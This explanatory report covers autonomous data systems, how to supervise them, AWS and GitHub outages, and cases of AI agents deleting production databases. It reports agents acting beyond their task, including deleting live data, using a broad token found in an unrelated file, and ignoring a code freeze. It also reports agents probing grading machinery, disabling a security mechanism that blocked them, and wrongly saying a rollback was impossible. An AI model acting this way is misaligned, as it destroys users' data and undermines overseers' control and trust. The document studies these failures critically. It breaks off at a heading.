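# Autonomous data systems: how they fail, who answers for them, and how people can keep control

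## What is a fully autonomous data system?

An autonomous data system is software that chooses and makes changes to databases, data pipelines or their infrastructure without a person approving each change. A database stores records so that programs can look them up and update them. A data pipeline moves records from one store to another and usually cleans or reshapes them. Companies have automated parts of this work for decades, with scripts that take a backup every night or add a server when traffic rises, but a person decided in advance what each script would do. An autonomous system chooses the action itself. In a fully autonomous system, people would neither request the work nor supervise it.

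An organisation's data stack is the set of layers that store, move, check, govern and analyse its data. *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?*, by Agarwal, Amini and colleagues at IBM Research (2025), proposes handing all of those layers to agents. An agent is a program built on a large language model, the technology behind AI chatbots, that plans steps and carries them out through tools such as database commands and cloud interfaces. The paper calls this scheme "Agentic DataOps" and explains it through a single product.

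### One product and the people behind it

A financial analyst wants a service that forecasts the performance of Asian and European mutual funds. It has to respond quickly, comply with the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law), be good value for money, use high-quality data and be open only to certain users.

Today that request passes through five people. A data steward acquires the datasets, registers them in the company's data catalogue, and records their lineage, the trail from each figure back to its source. A data engineer sets up the pipelines, and in practice also chooses the databases and designs the schema, which defines their tables and columns. For the fund service, the engineer might choose PostgreSQL for prices and other tabular data, a second database for searching the text of company filings, and the scheduling tool Airflow to run the pipelines in order. A site reliability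 engineer (SRE) keeps the service available and fast. The chief information security officer reviews who may read which data. A data scientist designs the forecasting model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a few hours' work takes days or weeks because these people work in silos and coordinate by hand.

Agents would take over nearly all of this work. One would compare database engines against the expected queries, set up the best one and write the first schema. Others would search for data sources, generate pipelines, watch them for anomalies and repair them, label personal data, enforce access rules, train models and build dashboards. The paper also describes several difficulties. Query speed varies between engines, so an agent would have to build test schemas and measure performance before choosing one. A change that speeds up one query can slow another, so the agent would have to consider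 the whole workload. A model's training data also rarely includes a particular business's rules for what counts as good data.

The proposal reports no known earlier work on a fully autonomous stack. It leaves people three jobs: clarifying the goal, approving actions that change state, and receiving the results. The approval step is in tension with the aim of a fully autonomous data estate. Creating a table, adding a server and revoking a user's access all change state, so a strict reading would require a person to approve most of what the agents do beyond inspecting the system. Yet one of the proposal's performance measures is the share of tasks completed without human input, so every approval counts against the system. The proposal also says that critical changes often need human oversight and careful validation, and it leaves the removal of both to future research. Approval therefore seems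 to be a provisional arrangement.

### From self-tuning databases to agents

Databases started to manage themselves well before language models arrived. A large database has many adjustable settings, which administrators call knobs, such as how much memory to reserve and how many connections to accept. It also has indexes, extra structures that make some queries faster and writes slower. Early self-tuning tools recommended knob settings and indexes, and an administrator decided whether to apply them. In 2017, Andrew Pavlo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Peloton, a research database meant to forecast its workload from past queries and make changes, such as building an index, ahead of demand and without an administrator. They called it a self-driving database. The same year, Oracle announced its Autonomous Database, a cloud service marketed as self-driving that handles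 its own tuning, patching and backups.

In a parallel effort called AIOps, IT operations engineers used machine learning to spot anomalies, group related alerts and suggest root causes. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) recounts that early AIOps systems supported decisions, and human operators carried them out.

Both efforts at first used language models only to make recommendations. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this developed in database tuning. In LLMTune, the language model proposes a starting configuration and a conventional statistical optimiser refines it. A later system, λ-Tune, does without the optimiser. Its language model writes several candidate configurations, and a cost model helps to choose among them. Once language models could call tools, they could also carry out their recommendations.

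That last step greatly widened the range of possible actions. A self-driving database of the 2017 kind chose from a list of known optimisations, and its engineers could study each one beforehand. An agent with a command line can attempt anything its credentials allow, including actions nobody anticipated.

### Levels of autonomy

Vendors and researchers use the term "data agent" for both simple question-answering tools and systems meant to work as autonomous data scientists. Car makers had the same problem with "self-driving", so the engineering body SAE created a six-level standard that states what the driver and the car each do. Zhu and colleagues adapt the idea to data work.

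They write the division of labour as two functions. The first, π(T, D, E) → P, chooses a pipeline P for a task T, given some data D and an environment E (the database, its tools and interfaces). The second, ε(P, D, E) → O, executes that pipeline to get an output O. At level 0 a person does both. At level 1 a person still does both, but execution also uses the model's reply r to a question. At level 2 the agent takes over parts of ε, and at level 3 it takes over π as well. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) places existing systems on the scale.

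| Level | Who acts | Who supervises | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | People do everything | People | An administrator setting knobs by hand |
| L1, assistance | People, using the agent's suggestions | People check and run each suggestion | λ-Tune (tuning), Andromeda (configuration debugging) |
| L2, partial autonomy | The agent runs procedures inside a workflow that people designed | People manage the workflow | Rabbit (tuning), R-Bot (query rewriting), D-Bot (diagnosis) |
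| L3, conditional autonomy | The agent designs and runs the workflow | People review plans and outcomes | "Proto-L3" only: Google's BigQuery, Snowflake's Cortex, Xata Agent |
| L4, high autonomy | The agent finds problems unprompted and fixes them | Nobody | None |
| L5, full autonomy | The agent also invents new methods | Nobody | None |

A fully autonomous data system is one at L4 or higher. Luo and colleagues call L4 and L5 speculative. Proto-L3 is also a cautious label, because the products it covers run workflows of several steps, but mostly from ready-made operations and in curated settings. These products also lean towards analysis. Of the thirteen that Luo and colleagues compare, only Xata Agent tunes a database's configuration. The IBM proposal, with its approvals in place, belongs at L3.

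A system's level doesn't determine whether a person must approve its changes. An L2 tuner that adjusts settings in a loop, with nobody approving each adjustment, is already an autonomous data system in a small way, while a far more capable L3 agent that stops for permission before every change is not. The level also doesn't show how well the supervisor understands what is going on. At L3, a person counts as supervising whether they study a plan for an hour or glance at it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) traces the standard complaints about such scales (lost awareness of the situation, changing context, misplaced trust) to this gap, since the scales focus on who decides and who acts and largely leave out how people come to understand the situation.

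### Control and oversight

Regulations and company policies often require "human oversight" without explaining how to achieve it. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. Control aims to prevent failures through operational measures that people set up beforehand or apply while the system runs. Oversight works through policy and governance, or through reviews of what the system did, so that people can detect and repair failures and change the incentives or rules that produced them.

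A database login is a simple example of control. An operator might give the agent an account that can read every table and create indexes but cannot delete tables. If the agent sends a deletion command, the database rejects it, whatever the agent's reasoning. An example of oversight is a team that meets each week to read the agent's audit trail, the record of who or what did what, when, on whose authority and for what stated reason. If the team finds that the agent has created forty redundant indexes, it can have them removed and change the policy on new ones. Because the review takes place after the agent acts, it could not have prevented those indexes, but the policy change may prevent more.

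Oversight and control depend on each other. An alarm that sounds when a table starts losing rows is a form of oversight, but it prevents nothing unless somebody can pause the agent, which is control. The distinction can also depend on how the system is described. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory whose inspectors reject faulty goods. A manager may describe the inspectors as outside oversight of the production line or as a control within one larger system. A reviewer who checks an agent's schema changes before they take effect can also be described either way. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, as long as the organisation states its method of supervision and can show how the method achieves its goal.

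To control an autonomous system, people must either define its limits in advance or judge each case in real time. Engineers routinely define limits in advance for narrow machines such as fuel-injector pumps, which run too fast for human attention. They can do this because they know the whole system and every condition it will meet. This approach is much less suited to a data stack that agents are free to redesign, because limits written for last month's tables may not apply to this month's. A person must then judge each case in real time, and may not be able to keep up.

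### How capable the systems are now

Two academic benchmarks from 2026 test agents on running infrastructure. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) deploys applications together with data systems such as MongoDB and MySQL, then introduces a fault. The agent must name the cause and repair the damage. A language model grades the diagnosis against a checklist, and a program inspects the live system to see whether the repair worked. The 90 problems range from a wrong port number to failing disks.

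The best performer was Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, running the model Sonnet 4.6. It diagnosed and repaired the fault correctly in 60.7% of runs, and in 53.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances such as a briefly slow network. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the true fault but disregarded it. On 13 problems of kinds missing from earlier benchmarks, Claude Code scored 28.2%. It unexpectedly scored higher, 48.7%, on the same 13 with the disturbances added, so a set this small supports only the rough conclusion that unfamiliar failures are harder.

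A successful repair was weak evidence that the agent had understood the problem. When agents misdiagnosed the problem, they still fixed the system 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and model. They did so either by applying a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom or by trying again until the symptom went away. An agent's stated reason for a change may therefore be false even when the change works.

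*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models. It gave 18 combinations of agent program and model three attempts at each of twelve tasks, with unrestricted privileges on the machines and typically half an hour. The tasks include recovering a damaged database, removing a dead server from a cluster that runs the Cassandra database, and deploying a storage system from scratch. Claude Code with Fable 5 had the highest mean score, 89.2%, and finished 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which did best in SREGym, averaged 52.6% here. SREGym's figures probably understate what current models can do, but twelve tasks are too few to show by how much.

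Most of the remaining failures are ones an operator would notice late. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked again, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last (after a restart, for instance), and 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up after themselves. The cleanup checks came from only two tasks, so the last figure may not be typical of agents in general.

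Gao and colleagues also had a language model screen the agents' logs for dangerous conduct. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, none of them from the top-scoring combination. Twenty-two probed the grading machinery, and in one of those cases the agent fetched the published solution. Three were destructive, meaning they removed data or service in ways that may be irreversible. Examples include deleting a live copy of Cassandra data and wiping a server to force it back into its cluster. The other two switched off a security mechanism across seven machines because one of its rules was blocking the agent's work. The screening kept only positive findings, and logs were missing for some runs, so the absence of flagged commands is weak evidence that an agent behaved safely. Some damage also looks like harmless inspection. The database SQLite can keep recent changes in a separate file, the write-ahead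 log, until it merges them into the main one. For 13 of the 18 combinations, in at least one attempt, the agent opened a database or ran a similar diagnostic step before preserving the evidence, which can destroy data needed for recovery.

Benchmarks run on machines that nobody depends on. Engineers usually separate production, the live environment that users rely on, from staging, a copy where they test changes. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent working on eight production incidents in ten days, six of them in the part of a dispatch service that keeps simultaneous database changes from colliding. The agent reached the right answer every time, but along the way it often announced a wrong cause and shipped a fix for it. The team deployed to production two to four times on every incident day. In one incident, measurements refuted six hypotheses before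 the team found that raising a single limit from five to eight was enough.

Large operators describe more cautious arrangements. Microsoft engineers used a system called *GraphMind* (2026) for 194 investigations across four cloud database services over twelve weeks, and an on-call engineer started each one. Of the failures, 45% involved services or faults that the system's knowledge did not yet cover, and 35% came from diagnostic data that had expired before anyone requested it. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes a scheme for network operations that automatically raises and lowers an agent's authority. Google's *AI in SRE* describes guardrails on agents in production and nightly tests of their readiness, but gives no results.

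In all three accounts, people describe their own system. They chose what to count and whether to publish, and a reader cannot tell which incidents they left out. The wider literature offers little production evidence to make up for this. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviews 1,794 studies of the reliability and scalability of cloud, edge and AI systems. Of the 1,003 studies whose abstracts revealed the evaluation setting, only 15.8% used production data or deployments. The review lists dependable operation by agents among the field's main gaps.

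### Why autonomy strains control and accountability

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. In SREGym, OpenAI's coding agent Codex took an average of 376 seconds to finish a repair. A reviewer who wants to understand each change before it is made will often take longer than the agent, and the service may be down in the meantime.

Scale makes this worse. In one InfraBench attempt, a single agent took 1,630 steps on a single task. Agarwal and colleagues expect a working stack to need many agents, written by different teams and even different companies. The logs from a busy night could easily be longer than anyone will read in the morning, and it may be unclear which supplier's agent started the problem.

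Agents also act across layers that organisations have so far kept separate. In the fund example, a poor forecast leads an agent to process the data more heavily. When this fails to help, agents add new data sources, enlarge the storage to hold them, rerun the pipelines and train a new model. Much of this work goes through the control plane, the part of a service that configures and manages it rather than serving data to users. Control-plane credentials often allow the holder to delete a database as well as resize it, so an agent assigned a modest repair can do great damage. Existing limits mostly follow the old division of labour. The security officer approved the access rules and the engineer approved the storage budget, but neither approved the full sequence of changes.

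Accountability is hardest to establish when the cause of a failure lies far from its symptoms. When Clark and colleagues made a disk return intermittent read errors, the agents blamed the application's error handling and did not propose examining the disk in any run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds a similar distance between cause and symptom within the agents' own work. In 95 failed runs of general-purpose agent systems, the median path from the original fault to the visible symptom was five steps. In 85 of those runs, the fault crossed from one domain to another, typically when one agent passed a mistaken belief to a second, which acted on it. These were not data systems, but an error can travel through at least as many places in a data stack.

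Suppose an agent moves a table to cheaper storage, which delays a price feed and makes the fund's forecasts less accurate. The data scientist thinks the model needs retraining, while the data engineer sees that the pipelines finished without an error. If anyone approved the move, they saw only a request to save money.

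## How can automation bring down the service it runs?

These difficulties can arise without a language model. On the night of 19 October 2025, software following rules that engineers had written erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database service from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Both customers and many of AWS's own products use DynamoDB, which is why the disruption lasted into the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence of events. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team added several missing details in a conference talk that December, and Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* is a machine-made transcript of the talk.

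### How the address disappeared

Programs reach DynamoDB by a fixed name. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the numerical address of a load balancer, which spreads requests across many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), and their capacity changes constantly. AWS has to keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date for DynamoDB alone, so it automated the work.

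Two kinds of program share the job. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, a text file that lists which ones should receive traffic and in what proportions. The DNS Enactors carry out the plans by changing records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Each region has three Enactors, each in a separate zone, and all three attempt the same work so that updates continue if one zone fails.

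An Enactor builds a complete new set of records beside the live set instead of editing it, then points the public name at the new set. An operator can undo the change by pointing the name back at the old set. Each endpoint, one of the several names through which programs can reach DynamoDB, has a lock that only one Enactor can hold at a time. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. Because old sets of records pile up, an Enactor also deletes any plan many generations older than the one it has just installed.

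On 19 October these arrangements combined badly. With the invented plan numbers that Howard used for illustration, the sequence ran roughly as follows:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force. It makes this check once, at the start.
2. A loses the lock to the other Enactors several times in a row and waits after each attempt.
3. The Planner keeps issuing plans, and Enactor B installs plan 145 on every endpoint.
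4. B begins its clean-up. At the same moment A finally gets the lock for the main regional endpoint and installs plan 110 over plan 145.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The public name now leads to no address at all.

AWS's summary mentioned only "unusually high delays" in one Enactor. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely asked what had slowed it down and why a clean-up would delete live records. Howard attributed the delays to a run of lost locks, which are normally spread evenly across all three Enactors. He said the designers had considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, but thought this harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not considered a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it as soon as it went live.

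Even then, the next update should have filled the empty record, but another safeguard prevented it. Whenever an Enactor changed the public name, it also updated a rollback record so that operators could quickly return to the plan that had just been active. Both changes belonged to one transaction, so either both took effect or neither did. With the active plan gone, the code had nothing to write into the rollback record and could not handle that case, so every new plan failed. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) counts five mechanisms that engineers had added to improve reliability but that contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transaction and the rollback record.

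Engineers therefore had to repair the records by hand, and parts of the design slowed them down. The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms and took fifteen minutes to find one that pointed directly to the cause. The records were named with long random identifiers, which are hard to tell apart late at night. Many of the recovery tools also worked through the Enactors, so those tools failed when the Enactors did.

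### How the failure spread

The times below are in Pacific Daylight Time, three hours behind Northern Virginia, where the affected region is. All come from AWS except the time the DNS automation was disabled, which Howard gave as 12:38 UTC.

| Time (PDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 Oct, 11:48 PM | The clean-up deletes the active plan, and programs can no longer find DynamoDB in the region |
| 20 Oct, 12:38 AM | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS records as the source |
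| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the DNS records; customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers restrict incoming work and begin restarting the software that manages physical servers |
| 5:28 AM | New virtual servers start to launch again |
| 5:30 AM | Some load balancers begin to drop connections |
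| 5:38 AM | AWS finishes disabling the DNS automation in every region |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers disable the load balancers' automatic failover |
| 10:36 AM | New virtual servers get their network settings at normal speed |
| 1:50 PM | Server launches return fully to normal |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

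DynamoDB itself recovered in under three hours. Most of the remaining disruption came from systems that could not handle its outage or recovery.

One of them was EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so the leases slowly expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Existing virtual servers kept running, but a physical server without a lease could not accept new ones. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and the program then queued more. AWS calls this congestive collapse and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several remedies before the restarts that began at 4:14 AM cleared the queues.

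Launches then resumed, but each new virtual server also needs network settings before it can communicate, and a backlog of these settings had built up. The delays grew from 6:21 AM, and servers started without a working connection.

This caused trouble for the Network Load Balancer, a product that distributes customers' traffic. It regularly runs health checks and removes from DNS any machine that fails. The health-check system had put new virtual servers into service before their network settings arrived, so some checks failed even though the machines behind them were healthy. A machine returned to DNS when its next check succeeded, but it might later be removed again. This switching overloaded the health-check system and slowed its checks. The delays triggered a larger response, an automatic failover that takes a load balancer's capacity in a whole zone out of service.

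Failover makes sense when a zone has really failed and the other zones have room for its traffic. Here, bad measurements caused it to remove working capacity, and applications left with too little started dropping connections. Disabling the failover at 9:36 AM brought the healthy machines back, and the connection errors stopped more than four hours before EC2 fully recovered.

As a remedy, AWS proposed "velocity control", a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. Suppose an application has equal capacity in three zones and needs half of the total. It can lose one zone and keep working with the remaining two-thirds, but if it loses two, only a third remains and users see errors, even if every machine is healthy. A limit of one zone would protect the application without anyone having to establish whether the health checks were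 right. However, if two zones really had failed, the load balancer would keep sending some traffic to failed machines. AWS gave no figure for the limit it was planning.

### Turning the automation back on

AWS reported in its summary that it had disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and would fix the race before re-enabling them. A race is a fault that depends on the order in which simultaneous processes act. At the time, the team knew that a race existed but not exactly how it worked, and the same software ran in every region. With the automation off, the existing addresses stayed as they were. DynamoDB could not easily add capacity, but the team plans capacity weeks or months ahead, so it could wait. According to Kazuya's transcript, the team had a validated fix by 22 October, deployed it to a first region by 24 October, and had the automation running again everywhere by 28 October.

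Ordinary testing does little to validate such a fix, because a test could run a million times without producing the order of events that causes the failure. The team instead wrote a formal model, which describes mathematically every state the system can reach, so that software can search for states that break a stated rule. The model showed that the original design had been correct, but small later changes to the code had introduced the race. As Surfing Complexity points out, a formal model made at design time would therefore not have caught it.

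The team also used Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, to find where the running code differed from the model. Some of the differences Q reported were deliberate simplifications in the model, while others had led to the race. The team repeated the comparison after the fix, and Q confirmed the repair. This is reasonable evidence that this race is gone, but it doesn't prove that the code matches the model. When the team asked Q to trace the outage through the logs, Q picked out a failure at 6:49:33 UTC. The outage had begun at 6:48, so that failure was an effect of it.

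Howard also described changes that would limit the damage from a future fault. DynamoDB is moving towards separate cells, each with its own DNS name and DNS management, so that one bad plan can no longer cut off a region. Another idea is to slow down routine updates. Most plans came from adding capacity or shifting traffic in bulk, which can take hours without harm. Howard thinks the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had issued fewer plans. Urgent changes could go through a separate fast lane, but engineers would rarely use it, so they could not be confident that it would work in an emergency.

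### GitHub's 43 seconds

Seven years earlier, a much shorter fault had caused a longer disruption at GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains that the company kept its records about projects and users in clusters of MySQL databases. In each cluster, one server, the primary, accepted new data, and the others copied from it. A program called Orchestrator monitored the clusters and selected a new primary if the old one became unreachable.

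At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance on optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre. Orchestrator ran on machines in several places and acted only if a majority of them agreed. The machines on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach one another, so they formed a majority and began moving the primaries to the West Coast. The connection came back after 43 seconds, and GitHub's applications started writing to the new primaries.

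By then the two coasts held different data. The East Coast servers had accepted a few seconds of writes that never reached the West, including 954 on one of the busiest clusters. The West Coast servers were accepting new writes that the East did not have. Moving the primaries straight back would have put users' data at risk. The West Coast servers held more than half an hour of new writes by the time engineers chose to keep them.

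That decision made the site unusable for many people, because applications in the East had to send most of their database calls across the country. Engineers paused some features and rebuilt the East Coast databases, at first from backups. Copying and loading several terabytes took hours. GitHub tested the backup procedure daily, but it had never had to rebuild a whole cluster from backups. The East Coast primaries were back at 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of read-only copies were still hours behind, so users saw inconsistent pages. GitHub declared the incident over at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service. It lost no user data, but staff had to reconcile the stranded writes by hand.

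GitHub concluded that Orchestrator had behaved as configured. As a remedy, GitHub stopped it from moving a primary between regions but kept automatic failover within a region, which is generally safe.

### Why reasonable steps led to an outage

Both systems acted on information that was correct when they got it. Amazon's Enactor compared plan ages once and relied on the result long afterwards. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), an independent formal model, shows that the race cannot occur if an Enactor receives a plan, applies it and cleans up in a single uninterruptible step. When those are three separate steps, another Enactor can act between them, and the model reaches a state in which the system deletes the active plan. Separate steps are faster because nothing has to wait for a slow one to finish. The model shows that this sequence is possible, but not which change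 to Amazon's code allowed it. GitHub lost its connection for less than a minute, but the failover left the company with a day of repairs. A rule requiring a one-minute wait before moving a primary across the country would probably have avoided the outage. In a real disaster, the same rule would have delayed recovery by a minute.

Both systems failed despite having some coordination. Amazon's lock allowed only one Enactor at a time to change an endpoint, but it did not ensure that the Enactor holding the lock had a current plan, or that the clean-up would not delete whatever was live. Orchestrator's machines reached a valid majority in their vote, but the applications had no part in it and could not work with a primary on the other coast. Agreement among the controllers is therefore not enough if what they agree on does not suit the programs that depend on them.

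Another weakness was that the recovery mechanisms assumed a healthy starting point. An Enactor needed an active plan to install the next one. GitHub could safely move a primary back only if the server taking over had all the data. A smaller failure at AWS followed the same pattern. The customer support site moved to another region as designed, and engineers had built it to bypass a subsystem for account data if that subsystem failed to respond properly. During the outage the subsystem returned invalid answers, which did not trigger the bypass, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A safeguard that waits for an error message would also miss DynamoDB's empty DNS record, because anyone who looked up the name got a successful reply containing no addresses.

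An automated response that makes sense for a single fault can do harm when a common cause triggers it across a region. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, replaces the server beneath a database node when the node's credentials expire. During the outage, credentials expired and replacement servers could not launch, so the automation left the affected clusters stuck halfway through a modification, unable to answer queries. Operators finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB had recovered. The retried leases and the zone failovers went wrong in much the same way.

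### Does automation prevent more outages than it causes?

The usual reply is that outages like these attract attention because they are rare, while nobody notices the failures that automation prevents. Some direct evidence supports this. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that in April 2018, automated repair software at Facebook fixed 99.7% of failures in rack switches, 99.5% in fabric switches, and 75% in the core devices that connect data centres. Technicians would otherwise have had to deal with all of them. Many of the faults were simple, though. Half of the repairs involved turning a port off and on again, and another 4% involved collecting details and assigning the problem to a technician. The software also did worst on the core devices, whose repairs had the highest priority. The repair rates also don't count any failures that the software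 itself caused.

Overall reliability is another argument for automation. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Roman Siewko, a consultant who thinks practitioners should look at the long-run numbers before they redesign anything. He put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. These figures are high, but they also show how much a single outage can matter. Availability of 99.95% over five years means about 22 hours of downtime, and by Siewko's count the October outage lasted about 15 hours. Spare hardware and human engineers also contribute to availability, so the figures don't measure the effect of automation alone.

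AWS also publishes summaries of its largest outages. The list has 18 entries from April 2011 to October 2025, a little over one a year. It gives a rough idea of how often a large cloud provider has a major failure, but it doesn't count the failures that automation prevented, and the titles rarely indicate whether automation played a part.

A fair test would compare similar services with and without automation and weight each outage by its severity. AWS unintentionally came closest to such a test when it ran DynamoDB's DNS without the automation for several days. But those days included no urgent need for capacity, so they are weak evidence about a whole year, and nobody could maintain hundreds of thousands of records by hand for long. It is therefore plausible but unmeasured that automation prevents more outages than it causes. AWS and GitHub both acted as if this were true. AWS had its DNS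 automation running everywhere again within eight days, and GitHub restricted automatic failover only between regions.

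## How do AI agents come to delete live data?

An agent with a command line can take actions that engineers didn't write in advance, unlike the software behind the AWS and GitHub outages. Since 2025, several developers have reported that an agent deleted a live database while trying to repair or inspect something else. As far as their accounts show, the agent misjudged what a command would affect, and its credentials allowed the deletion.

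Almost all the evidence comes from the people who lost the data and the companies whose products they were using. Both have an interest in who gets blamed, so their accounts are worth comparing when an incident has more than one.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted the PocketOS production database. The agent was the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following sequence:

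1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give Railway commands. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
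4. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other operation, including deleting volumes.
5. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation step.
6. The volume belonged to production, and its backups disappeared with it.

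Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume.

Reports differ on which environment the agent was working in. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS was using it on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging. Both accounts could be true, because an agent assigned to staging could still reach production with the token it found.

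Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's access. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that were already available, including tokens for a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced one with too much access.

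Reports differ most on how much data PocketOS lost. At first, the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old, and he restored the service from that. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

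Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. He explains that the request had also deleted the backups' entries, which made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite for every customer. He doesn't say which copy Railway used or how long the recovery took. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the restoration by 30 April. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss", which describes the first weekend better than the outcome.

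Railway's main change was to delay deletions made through the older interface that the agent used. In its changelog of 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that it would keep volumes deleted this way for 48 hours, as it already did for volumes deleted from the dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how it presents the choice of tokens. Abdelwahab says the problem can't happen again. The delay makes this kind of loss recoverable if the customer notices within two days, but an agent with an account-wide token could still take the customer's service offline.

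### A code freeze at Replit

In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application over twelve days with an agent from Replit, an online coding service. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted the production database anyway. The Japanese trade publication @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* puts the loss at more than 1,200 records and says the agent had judged that recreating the tables was the "cleanest fix". Audience Intelligence's *Twelve days into the experiment* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had seen empty query results and panicked.

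The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin says the rollback worked, although Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, also stated that a rollback covers database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there, or started rebuilding on top of it.

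Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported.

### The wrong state file at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata, he described how he lost its course platform. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving a different website to AWS with the help of Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. It treats any resource missing from that file as nonexistent, and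 the command "terraform destroy" removes everything the file lists.

Grigorev had put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform started to create everything from scratch. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the job, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

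Grigorev told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer so the agent could use it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. When it had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one by one, it announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which would be simpler because Terraform had created them. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. But the state file now listed the course platform, and the command removed its database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' work.

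The automatic snapshots disappeared too. Grigorev upgraded to a faster AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his console. AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened only because the old state file also arrived halfway through the clean-up and nobody checked what it listed. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, so inexperience doesn't explain much either.

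### A command that looked harmless

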